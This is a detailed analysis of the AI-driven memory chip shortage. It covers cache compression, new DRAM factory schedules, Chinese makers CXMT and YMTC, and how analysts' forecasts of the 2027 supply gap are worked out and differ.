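Quantisation means storing each number with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a model's weights to about a quarter of their size. The rounding can make the model's answers worse, so developers often keep the most sensitive parts at higher precision. Rubin can calculate directly with 4-bit numbers.

Some newer models compress the KV cache. Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion weights, stores a short summary from which it can reconstruct the keys and values. The summary takes 576 numbers per token in each of the model's 61 layers, or about 70 kilobytes per token at two bytes per number. Llama 3.1 70B needs 328 kilobytes per token, although it has a fourteenth as many weights.

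Shrinking the cache helps a busy GPU more than shrinking the weights. The table uses the earlier example of a Rubin GPU with 288 gigabytes of memory.

| Change | Users | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|
| None (weights and cache at 8 bits) | 41 | 2,760 |
| Weights at 4 bits | 48 | 3,220 |
| Cache half the size | 83 | 5,540 |

Memory pooling lets several servers share memory that would otherwise sit unused in one of them. If ten servers each need up to a terabyte at busy times, but never more than seven terabytes in total, they can share a pool of seven terabytes instead of having ten terabytes installed separately. Pooling saves little memory if all the servers are busy at the same time. CXL, a standard connection for this purpose, lets general-purpose processors and GPUs use a common pool. According to *Memory bottlenecks in AI* (Anthony, 2026), Marvell is developing pools of HBM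 that GPUs reach over optical links, which the company says move data with a quarter of the energy that copper needs.

Hashrate Index reports that Nvidia's CMX storage platform lets servers keep KV caches in flash memory. ScaleFlux promotes controllers that let processors use NAND flash as extra memory (Anthony, 2026, *AI factories stall as GPUs wait on memory and storage data*). A fast SSD reads about 14 gigabytes per second, so reading the 5.2-gigabyte cache from the example takes 0.4 seconds, compared with 0.3 milliseconds from HBM. A 0.4-second wait is acceptable when a user comes back after a few minutes, but not for every token the GPU generates.

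Memory makers are developing faster kinds of flash to fill this gap. SK Hynix and SanDisk aim to sell high-bandwidth flash from 2030. Samsung plans to provide samples of its Z-NAND in 2028, and expects it to read about as fast as LPDDR5 and store ten times as many bits in the same area. Neither product will do much to ease the shortage before those dates. Samsung's design also uses single-bit cells, the type of NAND flash that industrial buyers already struggle to get.

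### Whether the savings reduce demand

In the example, halving the size of the cache roughly doubles a GPU's output, so the hardware cost of each token falls by about half. AI companies' total demand for memory then rises if customers use more than twice as many tokens, and falls if they use less than that.

Several suppliers expect use to grow by far more than that. Nvidia estimates that AI agents use up to 15 times as many tokens as older AI applications, and Samsung's Kim expects demand for running models to grow about 100-fold. Both companies profit from such growth, but an increase is plausible because lower costs also make it affordable to run long tasks that nobody would have run before.

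During the shortage, savings are unlikely to leave much memory unsold. In October, SK Hynix's customers were asking for more than twice the HBM it could supply. If those orders were genuine, customers would have to cut their needs by more than half before SK Hynix had any HBM left over, though the necessary cut would be smaller if the orders were inflated.

TrendForce expects that Nvidia's halving of LPDDR per module will not reduce its total demand, because Nvidia will use the memory it saves to build more modules. That leaves no extra LPDDR for phone makers, who need the same memory. TrendForce also expects HBM makers to ship 50–60% more bits in 2027 and still fall short of demand, even with smaller stacks under consideration.

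## How soon new factories can add supply

AI companies would probably use any memory they save to build more accelerators, so PC and phone makers will get more chips mainly if the memory makers produce more. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron are building factories, but few of these will add much supply before 2028.

### Stages of construction

The times in this table are approximate, and some stages overlap.

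| Stage | Usual time | Common causes of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Site, permits, power and water | 1–4 years, sometimes more | Environmental reviews, power lines, water rights |
| Foundations and building shell | 1–2 years | Shortage of construction workers |
| Clean room, the hall with filtered air where chips are made | 6–12 months | Pipes, filters and gas supply |
| Installing tools | 6–9 months for the first ones | Long waits for lithography machines |
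| Qualification, in which the maker and its customers test the chips | 3–6 months | Failed tests |
| Raising output and yield | 6–18 months | Defects, late tools |

In 2019, SK Hynix chose Yongin, south of Seoul, as the site for a group of factories. Disputes over permits and water delayed construction of the first factory until February 2025. The factory's first section was 86% complete by early November 2026, according to *골조 끝낸 SK하이닉스 용인 1기 팹, 내년 4분기 첫 양산…'트리니티팹'도 베일 벗었다* (이, 2026). SK Hynix plans to open the first clean room in February 2027 and ship the first volume wafers in the fourth quarter, almost three years after construction began and more than eight after the company chose the site.

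The forecast that the shortage will last to 2030 is based partly on a statement by SK Group's chairman, Chey, that new wafer capacity takes four to five years to add. That estimate seems reasonable for a project that still needs a site, but a maker with a prepared site can add capacity in about three years.

A new factory adds little supply at first. Suppose a clean room has space for 50,000 wafers a month and will eventually reach a yield of 90%. If it starts with 10,000 wafers a month and a yield of 50%, it produces as many good chips as 5,000 perfect wafers would, compared with 45,000 later. The company can therefore announce that production has started when the factory is at about 11% of its eventual output.

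The South Korean government wants new chip factories to open at least two years early (Wang, 2026, *South Korea aims to speed up chip fab openings by two years*). It plans to speed up approvals and infrastructure, which could save years at a new site but would not make tools arrive sooner or raise yields.

### Wafers, finer processes and conversions

Chipmakers can increase DRAM output by fitting more bits on each wafer, by converting lines that make something else, or by processing more wafers, which is the only one of the three that needs a new clean room.

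A finer process can add bits within a year or two. Micron expected its newest process, 1-gamma, to be the main source of its DRAM growth in 2026 and to account for most of its bits by the second half of the year. If a process fits 30% more bits on a wafer and its share of a maker's wafers rises from 10% to 50%, output grows by

(0.5 + 0.5 × 1.3) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 1.3) = 1.12,

or 12%. Once all the wafers have switched, growth from this source stops until the next process is ready. Each new process also tends to need more steps, so the same clean room may process fewer wafers. SK Hynix's finance chief, Kim Woo-hyun, said in October that it was getting harder to raise output this way, as 정 and 황 (2026), in *[IR] SK하닉 "신규 팹 건설 일정 앞당겨…클린룸, 단계별 오픈*, reported.

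Converting an existing factory is faster than building a new one because the building, power and water are already there. SK Hynix is turning its M15X factory in Cheongju into a base for making HBM, and in 2026 Micron bought a factory in Tongluo, Taiwan, from PSMC. But PSMC is one of the few makers of older DRAM, so Micron's purchase does not simply add to the world's clean-room space.

### The main projects outside China

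Memory makers rarely publish how many wafers a factory will process, so the table gives clean-room area where the company has announced it. For comparison, a football pitch covers about 7,000 square metres. The dates for Pyeongtaek, Micron's second Idaho factory, Taiwan and Singapore come from company announcements.

| Owner and site | Purpose | First output | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix, Cheongju (M15X) | DRAM for HBM | 2026 | Not published |
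| SK Hynix, Yongin, first section | DRAM, including HBM | Q4 2027 | Not published |
| SK Hynix, Yongin, second section | DRAM, including HBM | Around the start of 2029 (estimate) | Not published |
| Samsung, Pyeongtaek (P5) | DRAM, including HBM | 2028 | Not published |
| Samsung, Yongin | Memory share unclear | 2029 | Not published |
| Micron, Idaho 1 | DRAM | Mid-2027 | 56,000 m² |
| Micron, Idaho 2 | DRAM | End of 2028 | Not published |
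| Micron, New York | DRAM | 2029 | 56,000 m² per factory |
| Micron, Tongluo, Taiwan | DRAM | Second half of 2027 | 28,000 m² |
| Micron, Hiroshima, Japan | HBM | Around 2028, reportedly | Not published |
| Micron, Singapore | NAND flash | Second half of 2028 | 65,000 m² |

The estimate for Yongin's second section assumes that installing tools and testing will take about six months after June 2028, when SK Hynix plans to complete the building. Samsung originally planned its Yongin site for processors, so the site may add less memory than expected for its size.

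Chey said in July that no company had meaningful new capacity coming in 2027 (Moon, 2026, *South Korea’s SK chief warns AI memory shortage could turn geopolitical*). This is nearly right for the three largest makers' new factories, because Idaho, Tongluo and Yongin all start in mid-2027 or later. But output at M15X will still be rising in 2027, and Chey leaves out China.

SK Hynix's Indiana plant, budgeted at $3.87 billion, and its P&T7 plant in Cheongju will package HBM but process no wafers. The board approved another 7.09 trillion won ($4.8 billion) for P&T7 in July, according to Wang (2026), in *SK Hynix speeds P&T7 cleanroom rollout, keeps overall budget at KRW19 trillion*. Such plants can raise HBM output if packaging is the bottleneck, but the DRAM chips still have to come from existing wafer capacity. More packaging could therefore leave less DRAM for phones and PCs.

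South Korea also plans to double its memory capacity within five years, which means growth of about 15% a year. Samsung and SK Hynix would each invest 400 trillion won ($266 billion) in the southwest of the country, Yang and Li report. The two companies earn two thirds of the world's DRAM revenue but have some of their factories in China, so the plan could raise world capacity by somewhat less than two thirds by 2031. The southwestern factories will be built on the site of a military airfield in Gwangju and are therefore unlikely to produce chips before 2030. Most of any growth before then will have to come from Pyeongtaek, Cheongju and Yongin.

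### Which dates have moved

Most of the recent changes have brought projects forward.

| Project | Earlier date | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix, Yongin, first clean room | May 2027 | February 2027 |
| Samsung, Yongin, start of operations | 2030–2031 | 2029 |
| Micron, Idaho 1, first wafers | Second half of 2027 | Mid-2027 |
| Micron, New York, first DRAM | 2030 | 2029 |

*Samsung Electronics to bring forward opening of 1st Yongin chip plant* (The Korea Times, 2026) gives Samsung's new date. Micron gave the earlier date for its Idaho factory in September 2025 and changed it three months later, according to MarketBeat (2025).

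Several of these projects had previously slipped by much more. In 2022 Micron planned to open its first new clean room in Idaho in 2025. That date slipped by around two years, and Micron has since made up a few months. It also announced the New York factory in 2022 but didn't pour the first concrete until July 2026 (박, 2026, *4년 기다린 마이크론 뉴욕 메가팹…2029년부터 D램 생산*). Samsung stopped work on P5 after the glut of 2023 and resumed it in late 2025.

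SK Hynix has also shortened its schedule for building all its Yongin factories by 12 years (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*). The change mostly affects factories the company has not started to build, so it adds little supply before 2029.

### Capital spending

Micron has repeatedly raised its spending plans. In December 2025 it expected to spend about $20 billion in its 2026 fiscal year, which ended in early September. By March it expected to spend more than $25 billion that year and at least $10 billion more than that in fiscal 2027, according to Bloomberg's *Micron's Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026). By the end of September it planned to spend around $25 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027 and more in the second, for a total of over $50 billion.

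Doubling spending will not double supply growth, at least at first. 鲍 reports that most of Micron's increase is for buildings, which will not hold tools until later. Micron can easily afford it, since its operations generated $44 billion in cash in the last quarter of fiscal 2026, and customers have committed another $32 billion under long-term agreements, mostly as deposits.

SK Hynix committed an extra 21.6 trillion won ($14.5 billion) to Yongin in March 2026. It plans to spend 1,100 trillion won (about $710 billion) on three South Korean sites over several decades. According to 정 and 황, the company is building the shells of Yongin and M17, another new factory, early, but will open clean rooms in stages and install tools only as demand requires. Building the shells early saves up to two years if demand stays strong, and waiting to equip them limits losses if demand weakens. Because the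 equipment comes later, a finished building is little indication of how many chips SK Hynix will make.

### CXMT and YMTC

CXMT, the largest Chinese DRAM maker, earned 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, more than seven times as much as a year earlier (Chen, 2026, *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?*). That is 9% of TrendForce's industry total, which agrees with Counterpoint's estimate of CXMT's share.

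In July CXMT was building towards a capacity of 350,000 wafers a month, according to Li (2026), in *CXMT's US$4B IPO fuels DRAM capacity race toward 350,000 wafers a month*. Morgan Stanley estimates that it could reach 500,000 by 2028, about 15% of the world total, and that its bit shipments will grow by 40% a year between 2025 and 2028. Over three years that makes

1.4³ = 2.74

times the output. CXMT says that its fifth-generation process, now in mass production, yields at least 50% more chips per wafer than the fourth. If it moved all its output from one to the other, it would need 2.74 ÷ 1.5 = 1.83 times as many wafers to reach Morgan Stanley's figure. It would then have processed about 270,000 a month in 2025, which is plausible for a company on its way to 350,000.

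If CXMT's share of bits is also about 9%, 40% growth in its output would raise world DRAM output by about 3.6% in a year, enough to matter to the whole market.

CXMT has prototypes of a sixth generation with a more compact 4F² cell, where F is the width of the smallest feature that the process can make. A conventional DRAM cell covers 6F², so up to 50% more of the new cells could fit into the same area. The new cell is hard to manufacture because its transistor has to stand upright. CXMT plans to send customers samples of server modules by the end of 2026, but those samples won't show whether yields will be good in mass production.

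A lack of money is unlikely to limit CXMT's expansion. It raised 66.6 billion yuan ($10 billion) by selling shares in July, and its third-quarter profit was nearly as large. *China's CXMT Eyes Second Beijing Fab To Fight Memory Shortage* (Leong, 2026) describes early talks about funding another factory in Beijing, which would probably not produce much before 2029.

CXMT is aiming for 30% of the DRAM market by 2030, with a sixth large factory, according to *China's CXMT targets 30% DRAM memory market share by 2030* (Shilov, 2026). This looks very ambitious. Morgan Stanley's figures imply a world capacity of about 3.3 million wafers a month in 2028, and 30% of that is about a million. CXMT would have to double its capacity again in the two years to 2030, and add still more if its competitors grow.

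CXMT's chips have improved. A flagship phone uses its LPDDR6, the newest type of phone memory, according to *CXMT surging forward in memory race* (孙, 2026), an article in the state-owned China Daily. CXMT's server sales are stronger evidence, because cloud companies test memory thoroughly and a failure in a data centre is expensive. However, CXMT is still well behind in HBM, and its yields are lower than those of the big three.

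YMTC makes NAND flash, so its growth helps buyers of SSDs and phone storage but doesn't increase the supply of DRAM. Its Xtacking process makes storage denser and faster by building the memory cells and their control circuits on separate wafers and then bonding them, and Samsung has licensed YMTC's bonding patents. YMTC made a profit of 33.4 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, more than twice its profit for all of 2025. In September 2025 it set up a company to build a third factory in Wuhan, and it wants to raise 33 billion yuan on the Shanghai stock exchange.

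YMTC's growth may help phone and PC makers less than its volume suggests. Counterpoint expects server products to bring in 39% of YMTC's revenue by 2028, up from almost nothing in 2024.

### Restrictions on tools

Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to supply tools to Chinese factories that make DRAM at 18 nanometres or below, or NAND flash with 128 layers or more. YMTC is also on the Entity List, which restricts its purchases further. The Dutch government does not allow ASML to sell China its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns in a single step.

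CXMT can print similar patterns with older machines by exposing the same layer several times, but this takes longer and increases the risk of defects. The lack of EUV does not rule out modern DDR5, since Micron used no EUV before 1-gamma, but it becomes a greater handicap with each finer generation.

Chinese toolmakers are replacing some foreign suppliers. AMEC, which makes machines that etch patterns into chips, has had record orders. *CXMT sees tight DRAM supply through 2H26* (Li, 2026) reports that CXMT was testing Chinese-made tools for its production lines in September. If the tools work well, CXMT can expand without foreign licences, though a line with unfamiliar machines may take longer to reach a good yield.

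### Who buys Chinese memory

HP and Dell were testing CXMT's DRAM in early 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *RAM prices keep rising in 2026* (2026). HP reportedly planned to buy it if supply was still poor by mid-2026. An Acer marketing director told Tom's Guide that the company was looking at several smaller and new suppliers, but did not name them. Lenovo and the phone makers Huawei, Xiaomi and Oppo already use YMTC's storage.

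A 2022 law gives American PC makers a particular reason to be cautious about using Chinese memory. From December 2027, it prohibits US federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from CXMT or YMTC. HP and Dell sell to the government, so they would have to keep computers with Chinese memory separate from those they offer to federal customers. This is easier with consumer laptops sold in Asia or Europe.

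Apple planned in 2022 to use YMTC's flash memory in some iPhones but dropped the plan under political pressure. In July 2026 it was reportedly looking at Chinese chip suppliers again. Yang and Li write that investors worried about how this would affect the Korean makers. There is no firm evidence that Apple has placed a large order.

Chinese memory can help foreign buyers even if they never use it. When Xiaomi buys more from CXMT, it needs less from Samsung, which can then sell more to other customers. Laila Khawaja of the research firm Gavekal Technologies expects Chinese suppliers' gains at home to affect prices abroad.

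The Bank of Korea has modelled a scenario that combines a large expansion of Chinese supply, delays in AI investment and tighter financing. In that scenario, memory prices would be 15% below the bank's main forecast in 2027 and 51% below it in 2028, according to 홍 (2026), in *한은 "반도체 복합 충격 와도 내년 3%대 성장·수출 1조달러*. Because the three shocks are combined, the result does not show how much Chinese supply alone would lower prices.

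### DRAM output in 2027, 2028 and 2029

The project dates allow a rough estimate of how fast DRAM output can grow.

| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More wafers, including conversions | 4–7% | 7–12% | 8–15% |
| More bits per wafer | 7–12% | 7–12% | 7–12% |
| Effect of the shift to HBM | –6% | –3% | –3% |
| Growth in total DRAM bits | 5–13% | 11–22% | 12–25% |

The wafer figures are the least certain, because the makers do not publish their capacities. In 2027 the extra wafers come mainly from CXMT, M15X and existing Samsung factories. In 2028 Idaho 1, Tongluo and the first section of Yongin can produce for a full year. P5, Idaho 2 and the second section of Yongin add supply mainly from 2029. The upper figure for 2029 applies the pace of South Korea's doubling plan to the whole world.

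The 7% annual growth in bits per wafer is the average over the last decade, when density doubled. The 12% rate comes from the example with the finer process. The calculation of HBM's effect uses an assumed trade ratio of 3. HBM's share of wafers rises to 30% in 2027, as TrendForce expects, and then by an assumed four percentage points a year.

Multiplying the factors for 2027 gives between

1.04 × 1.07 × 0.94 = 1.05 and 1.07 × 1.12 × 0.94 = 1.13.

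CXMT alone could account for between a quarter and three quarters of that growth. If HBM and server memory grow by 27%, total supply must grow by 14% to keep the supply for phones, PCs and other products from falling. Even the upper growth estimate is slightly below that, so these other products would get between 2% and 18% less DRAM than in 2026. IDC's forecast of an 11.2% fall in PC shipments in 2027 is within that range.

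By 2029 the world would produce 30–70% more DRAM than in 2026. Growth could fall below this range if chipmaking tools arrive late or yields are poor, and could exceed it if makers find more production lines to convert. A fall in HBM orders would help other buyers sooner than any new factory, because makers could begin moving wafers back to conventional DRAM within months.

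## Forecasts of a record shortage in 2027

In September 2026 KB Securities, a South Korean broker, forecast a "historic shortage" of memory for 2027. Samsung and SK Hynix had given similar warnings in July. By late November, however, one bank thought supply could catch up with demand as early as mid-2027. Forecasters disagree mainly about demand, because the opening dates of new factories limit how fast supply can grow.

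### How analysts calculate the gap

Analysts estimate supply by multiplying the number of wafers each maker will process by the usable bits on each wafer. They estimate demand by multiplying the memory in each phone, PC, server or accelerator by the number that companies are likely to build. A billion phones with 8 gigabytes each, for example, need 8 billion gigabytes.

Banks usually publish the results as growth rates. In July UBS expected demand to grow by 36.2% in 2027 and supply by 19.3%, according to Zafar (2026), in *UBS doubles its DRAM price forecast as memory demand outpaces supply*. These figures seem to refer to DRAM. If supply had exactly met a demand of 100 units in 2026, the gap in 2027 would be

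136.2 − 119.3 = 16.9 units,

which is 12.4% of demand. The "17 points" in Zafar's headline are the difference between the growth rates, so they make the gap look larger than it is as a share of demand.

But the market was already short in 2026. If supply covered 95 of the 100 units demanded that year, it would reach 95 × 1.193 = 113.3 units in 2027, and the gap would be 17% of demand. Growth rates alone therefore show whether a shortage is getting worse, but not how large it is.

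### Why the gap never appears in sales

The forecast shortage is the extra memory, beyond the available supply, that customers would buy at the prices the analyst assumed. Actual sales in 2027 will equal supply, apart from changes in stocks. Either prices will rise until demand falls to match supply, or the makers will ration their output.

How far prices have to rise depends on how strongly buyers react to them. With UBS's figures, buyers have to give up 12.4% of what they wanted, so

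price multiple = (119.3 ÷ 136.2)^(−1/e),

where e is the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. At an elasticity of 0.5, prices have to rise by 30%. At 0.2, they have to rise by 94%. A small gap can therefore cause a very large price increase if the main buyers are cloud companies that hardly react to prices.

Even cloud companies have cut back a little by choosing smaller server modules, and phone makers have cut back much more. Herbst (2026) reports in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* that IDC expects phone shipments to fall by 16.7% in 2026. In June, Counterpoint had forecast a smaller fall.

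For PCs, the gap between DRAM supply and demand may largely close because PC makers will build fewer machines. TrendForce expects the supply of PC DRAM to fall by 7.9% in 2027 (이, 2026, *메모리 공급 과잉 우려, 사실인가*), while IDC expects PC shipments to fall by 11.2%. If both forecasts are right, there will be about 4% more DRAM for each new PC than in 2026.

Rationing closes the rest of the gap. Gerry Chen of Team Group said in November that memory makers were not delivering all the volume in the company's contracts, so it had to buy the rest on the spot market for 30–50% more than the contract price. That premium is hard to reconcile with September prices. A 16-gigabit DDR5 chip cost $48 under contract, according to figures cited on the same call, while the published spot price was about $25. The published price was for less thoroughly tested chips, so Chen may have meant a better grade, but the premium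 probably doesn't apply to the whole market.

### The forecasts from June to November

The table lists the main forecasts by date. Samsung's forecast comes from Chen's *Samsung* (2026), Micron's from Swain's *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says* (2026), and that of the Chinese consultancy Sigmaintell from Chiang's *Sigmaintell* (2026). Goldman Sachs's figures and TrendForce's revision come from 张's *美光股价较高点腰斩，超级存储周期还能走多远？* (2026), and BNP Paribas's forecast comes from 中财网's *巴黎银行警告内存周期提前见顶* (2026).

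| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Forecast for 2027 | When the shortage ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | June | No meaningful relief | End of 2027 at the earliest |
| UBS | July | Demand +36.2%, supply +19.3% | Second quarter of 2028 at the earliest |
| Samsung | July | Worse than 2026 | After 2028 |
| KB Securities | 7 September | Demand grows over 10 points faster than supply | – |
| Sigmaintell | 15 September | Gap narrows significantly | – |
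| Micron | End of September | Much tighter than 2026 | No date, but after 2028 |
| Team Group | 2 November | Worst until the end of June | Second half of 2028 at the earliest |
| Goldman Sachs | November | Gap of 5.1%, the tightest DRAM market in 15 years | 2028 |
| BNP Paribas | 24 November | Balance possible by the middle of the year | Mid-2027 |
| TrendForce | 25 November | DRAM still short, NAND flash prices falling | – |

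Memory would remain expensive even after the shortage ended. Ubrani of IDC said in June that PC prices were unlikely to return to 2025 levels even as memory makers added capacity over the following two years.

UBS's price forecasts have had mixed results. It expected third-quarter contract prices to rise 32% for DDR memory and 30% for NAND flash. In the quarter to early September, Micron's NAND prices rose about 30%, but its DRAM prices, which include HBM, rose only by a high-teens percentage.

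### KB's case for a historic shortage

KB's research chief, Kim Dong-won, expected demand for both DRAM and NAND flash to grow over 10 percentage points faster than supply. 卜, in *韩国券商：三星、SK海力士存储芯片库存不足10天*, writes that demand would exceed supply by that much, but 金融界's *AI基建投资激增，三星、SK海力士存储芯片库存告急* (2026) shows that KB was comparing growth rates.

Kim's strongest evidence is the makers' low stocks. According to KB, Samsung and SK Hynix had less than 10 days' supply left in the third quarter. That is under 3% of a year's output, so in 2027 they will have almost no stock to sell beyond what they produce. In the year to October 2025, by contrast, memory makers sold about 12 weeks' supply from stock.

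KB also expected the largest cloud companies to spend $1.3 trillion on AI infrastructure in 2027, 60% more than in 2026. It put memory's share of this spending at 14% in 2025, 40% in 2026 and 57% in 2027. The implied spending on memory is

$1.3 trillion ÷ 1.6 × 0.40 = $325 billion in 2026 and

$1.3 trillion × 0.57 = $741 billion in 2027,

or 2.3 times as much. If data centres get 27% more memory, as TrendForce expects for HBM and server DRAM, they would have to pay about 80% more per bit.

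The 57% figure looks too high. Estimates of memory's share of an Nvidia system range from 26% to 40%, and a data centre also needs buildings, cooling and a power supply. Ordinary servers and storage could raise the average, but probably not to 57%. TrendForce's figure for 2027, which KB cited in support, is even higher, at 68%.

An 80% price rise would also be well above other forecasts. Edaily's *반도체 가격 떨어져도 계약가 올랐다…비관론 정점* (2026) reports a forecast from 20 November that Samsung's and SK Hynix's average DRAM price would be 40% higher in 2027 than in 2026. Conventional DRAM would cost 45% more if prices followed the midpoints of TrendForce's ranges. Much of this increase has already happened. If contract prices stayed at their level in the fourth quarter of 2026, the average for 2027 would still be 27% higher than for 2026, because memory was much cheaper early in 2026.

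TechRadar's *Analyst talks of 'historic shortage' of RAM as AI boom ramps up* reported the forecast to English-speaking readers on 10 September. It relied on a Wccftech article, which relied on Business Korea, so KB is the original source for all three. KB was also recommending Samsung and SK Hynix shares, which had fallen 38% from their high.

A week later, Sigmaintell departed from the September outlook, forecasting that more DRAM capacity and changing demand would narrow the gap in 2027, with a possible downturn only in 2029.

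### Warnings from memory makers and module makers

Chey, the chairman of SK Group, gave the most extreme figures. In July he said that memory demand would grow by at least 50–60% in 2027 while supply would hardly grow, according to 조 (2026), in *최태원 "내년 메모리 수요 50% 이상 증가… 美에도 팹 지어야"*. If the market started in balance, supply would then fall short by 33–38% of demand, about three times the gap from UBS's figures and about seven times Goldman's 5.1%.

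Chey may have been describing demand from SK Hynix's own customers, which is mostly for AI memory. Phone and PC makers were cutting their orders, so total demand is unlikely to grow that fast. Chey was also arguing for faster factory construction and asking the government to provide the infrastructure. Still, Yang and Li report that SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, had also predicted in July that 2027 would be the worst year for supply in the industry's history.

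Samsung and Micron gave no comparable growth figures, but both were selling much of their future output in advance. Samsung was moving 60–70% of its capacity into binding multi-year agreements. Micron had committed more than 75% of its 2027 output by the end of September, much of it under take-or-pay contracts, which require customers to pay for the agreed volume even if they don't take it.

For module makers, these commitments matter more than total production. C.K. Chang, chief executive of the Taiwanese module maker Apacer, said on 24 July that the big memory makers might supply module makers with only 30% as much in 2027 as in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *DRAM chip supply to module makers could drop by more than 70%* (2026).

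The supply left for module makers can fall even if world output grows. In a hypothetical example, memory makers produce 100 units in 2026 and sell 90 to large customers, which leaves 10 for module makers. In 2027 they produce 110 units, but large customers take 107, which leaves 3.

| | 2026 | 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 110 | +10% |
| Large customers | 90 | 107 | +19% |
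| Module makers | 10 | 3 | –70% |

Because module makers get what is left over, a moderate rise in other customers' purchases can take away most of their supply.

Apacer acted on this forecast by increasing its inventory 48% in three months, to NT$12.4 billion ($383 million). It was also arranging a loan of up to NT$4 billion, partly to buy more chips. This suggests that Chang believed the warning, but it also gives Apacer an interest in prices staying high. Team Group has a similar interest, since its gross margin rose from 42.8% to 49.3% in the third quarter.

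### Hyperscaler spending

Nearly all the forecasts of a worse shortage assume that hyperscalers will spend much more in 2027. In July Bank of America estimated their capital spending at about $851 billion in 2026 and $1.15 trillion in 2027, an increase of 35%. KB's estimate of $1.3 trillion for AI infrastructure alone is 13% higher than Bank of America's total for 2027.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on these estimates. HBM and server modules took about 51% of DRAM bits in 2026. If all other demand stays flat, data-centre demand has to grow from 51 to 87.2 units to produce UBS's total of 136.2. Supply is 119.3 units, so the gap disappears if data centres want 16.9 units less, or

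16.9 ÷ 87.2 = 19%

less than expected. Spending of $1.15 trillion instead of $1.3 trillion would be 12% less. If orders for memory fell in proportion, the difference between the two spending estimates would remove more than half of UBS's gap.

Spending in dollars is also a poor measure of demand in bits. If a cloud company spends 35% more on memory while the average price rises by 45%, it gets 7% fewer bits. Analysts who treat all the extra spending as extra demand will overestimate the gap.

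Hyperscalers also need investors' money. They had raised about $244 billion by July, according to Bank of America, which saw this as a financing choice rather than a sign of financial stress. UBS expected them to keep raising money in the capital markets because of high memory prices. A fall in AI shares can affect memory orders, because investors who have lost money may demand better terms or refuse to finance a new data centre.

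### Results and revisions in October and November

The results and orders reported in October supported the forecasts for 2027. SK Hynix said that long-term agreements already covered more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. KB estimated that customers had booked about 80% of Samsung's planned memory output for 2027, including all its HBM, according to EconoTimes' *KB Securities Estimates Samsung Has Booked 80% of 2027 Memory Output* (2026). Binding orders are better evidence than spending forecasts, but they only show who will get the chips and don't show how many more chips customers want.

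Investors were less confident. On 3 November KB predicted that Samsung's and SK Hynix's shares would start to recover that month (전, 2026, *KB증권 “11월부터 반등 시작”...삼성전자 60만원·SK하이닉스 350만원 제시*). By 18 November they were on average 55% below their peak, according to Edaily's *반토막 난 삼전닉스, 지금이 기회?* (2026). Micron's shares fell another 11% on 24 November, to half their June high, and Samsung's and SK Hynix's fell about 10% and 11% the next day.

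Analysts responded mainly by lowering their expectations for 2028. Morgan Stanley wrote that memory makers' current business looked healthy and that investors were worried about the new factories due to start production. Goldman Sachs cut its target prices for Samsung and SK Hynix shares but raised its forecast for DRAM demand growth, 이 reports. It expects supply to grow by about 22% in 2028 and demand by about 17%. Taking its 5.1% gap for 2027 as a share of demand, supply in 2028 would be

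94.9 × 1.22 = 115.8 units

against a demand of 117, a gap of only 1%. If the gap shrinks steadily, it closes around autumn 2028, which is close to UBS's and Team Group's dates.

Reports differ on Goldman's price forecast for 2028. 이 reports that Goldman expects conventional DRAM prices to fall by about 20% that year. 张 reports that Goldman lowered its forecast for 2028 prices by about 20%, which would not necessarily mean a fall from 2027.

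BNP Paribas changed its date the most, moving the point at which it expects supply to match demand from mid-2028 to mid-2027. It cited possible permit delays to hyperscalers' data centres in 2028, less HBM in each Nvidia system, and falling PC and phone shipments. Few new factories will be producing much by mid-2027, so most of the change would have to come from weaker demand. Using less HBM per system may not lower total demand if Nvidia builds more systems. Permit delays are a more serious risk because a cloud company that cannot open a data centre in 2028 may postpone its 2027 orders.

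TrendForce had already found weaker demand in China, where cloud companies were buying less server DRAM and fewer SSDs. On 25 November it lowered its forecast for 2027 DRAM revenue to $1.15 trillion but still expected a shortage. It expected NAND flash prices to fall, with contract prices possibly starting to drop in the first quarter, and forecast NAND revenue of about $419 billion. NAND spot prices were already more than 20% below contract prices. Less than three months earlier, KB had forecast that both DRAM and NAND flash would become scarcer in 2027, but the NAND forecast now looked doubtful.

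## SK Hynix's forecast for 2030 and Acer's rebuttal

Most analysts who name a date expect the memory shortage to end in 2027 or 2028. SK Hynix expects it to last through 2030, and Jason Chen, Acer's chief executive, said in September 2026 that this was impossible. They disagree partly because SK Hynix is talking about the whole memory market, where data centres are the largest buyers, while Chen is talking about the parts that go into PCs.

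### Four statements from March to October

By February, Pua Khein-Seng, chief executive of Phison, a Taiwanese company that designs SSD controllers, had reportedly already said that memory makers' internal estimates showed the shortage lasting until 2030 or longer. ProPakistani's *AI boom could wipe out consumer electronics firms by 2026* (2026) took this from a summary on X of an interview in Chinese, so the wording is second-hand.

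SK Group and SK Hynix then made four statements of their own.

| Date in 2026 | Speaker | What falls short | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 March | Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK Group | Wafers across the industry, by more than 20% | Until 2030 |
| 10 July | Kwak Noh-jung, chief executive of SK Hynix | SK Hynix's own capacity | Beyond 2030 |
| 27 August | Kwak | Memory chips in general | To the end of 2030 |
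| 28 October | SK Hynix, with its quarterly results | Memory supply in general | Through 2030 |

Chey spoke to reporters at an Nvidia conference in San Jose, and accounts of the remarks differ. The Reuters report *SK Group chairman says wafer shortage to last until 2030* (Cherney and Yang, 2026) quoted Chey as saying that the shortage "could continue until 2030". Digital Watch reported more firmly that Chey expected the shortfall to stay above 20% through 2030. The gap could shrink each year and close in 2030 under the Reuters account, but under Digital Watch's, demand would have to grow as fast as supply for almost five years, and the remaining 20% gap would take still longer to close.

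Chey also said that Kwak would probably announce a plan to stabilise DRAM prices. In the following quarter, contract prices for conventional DRAM rose by about 60%.

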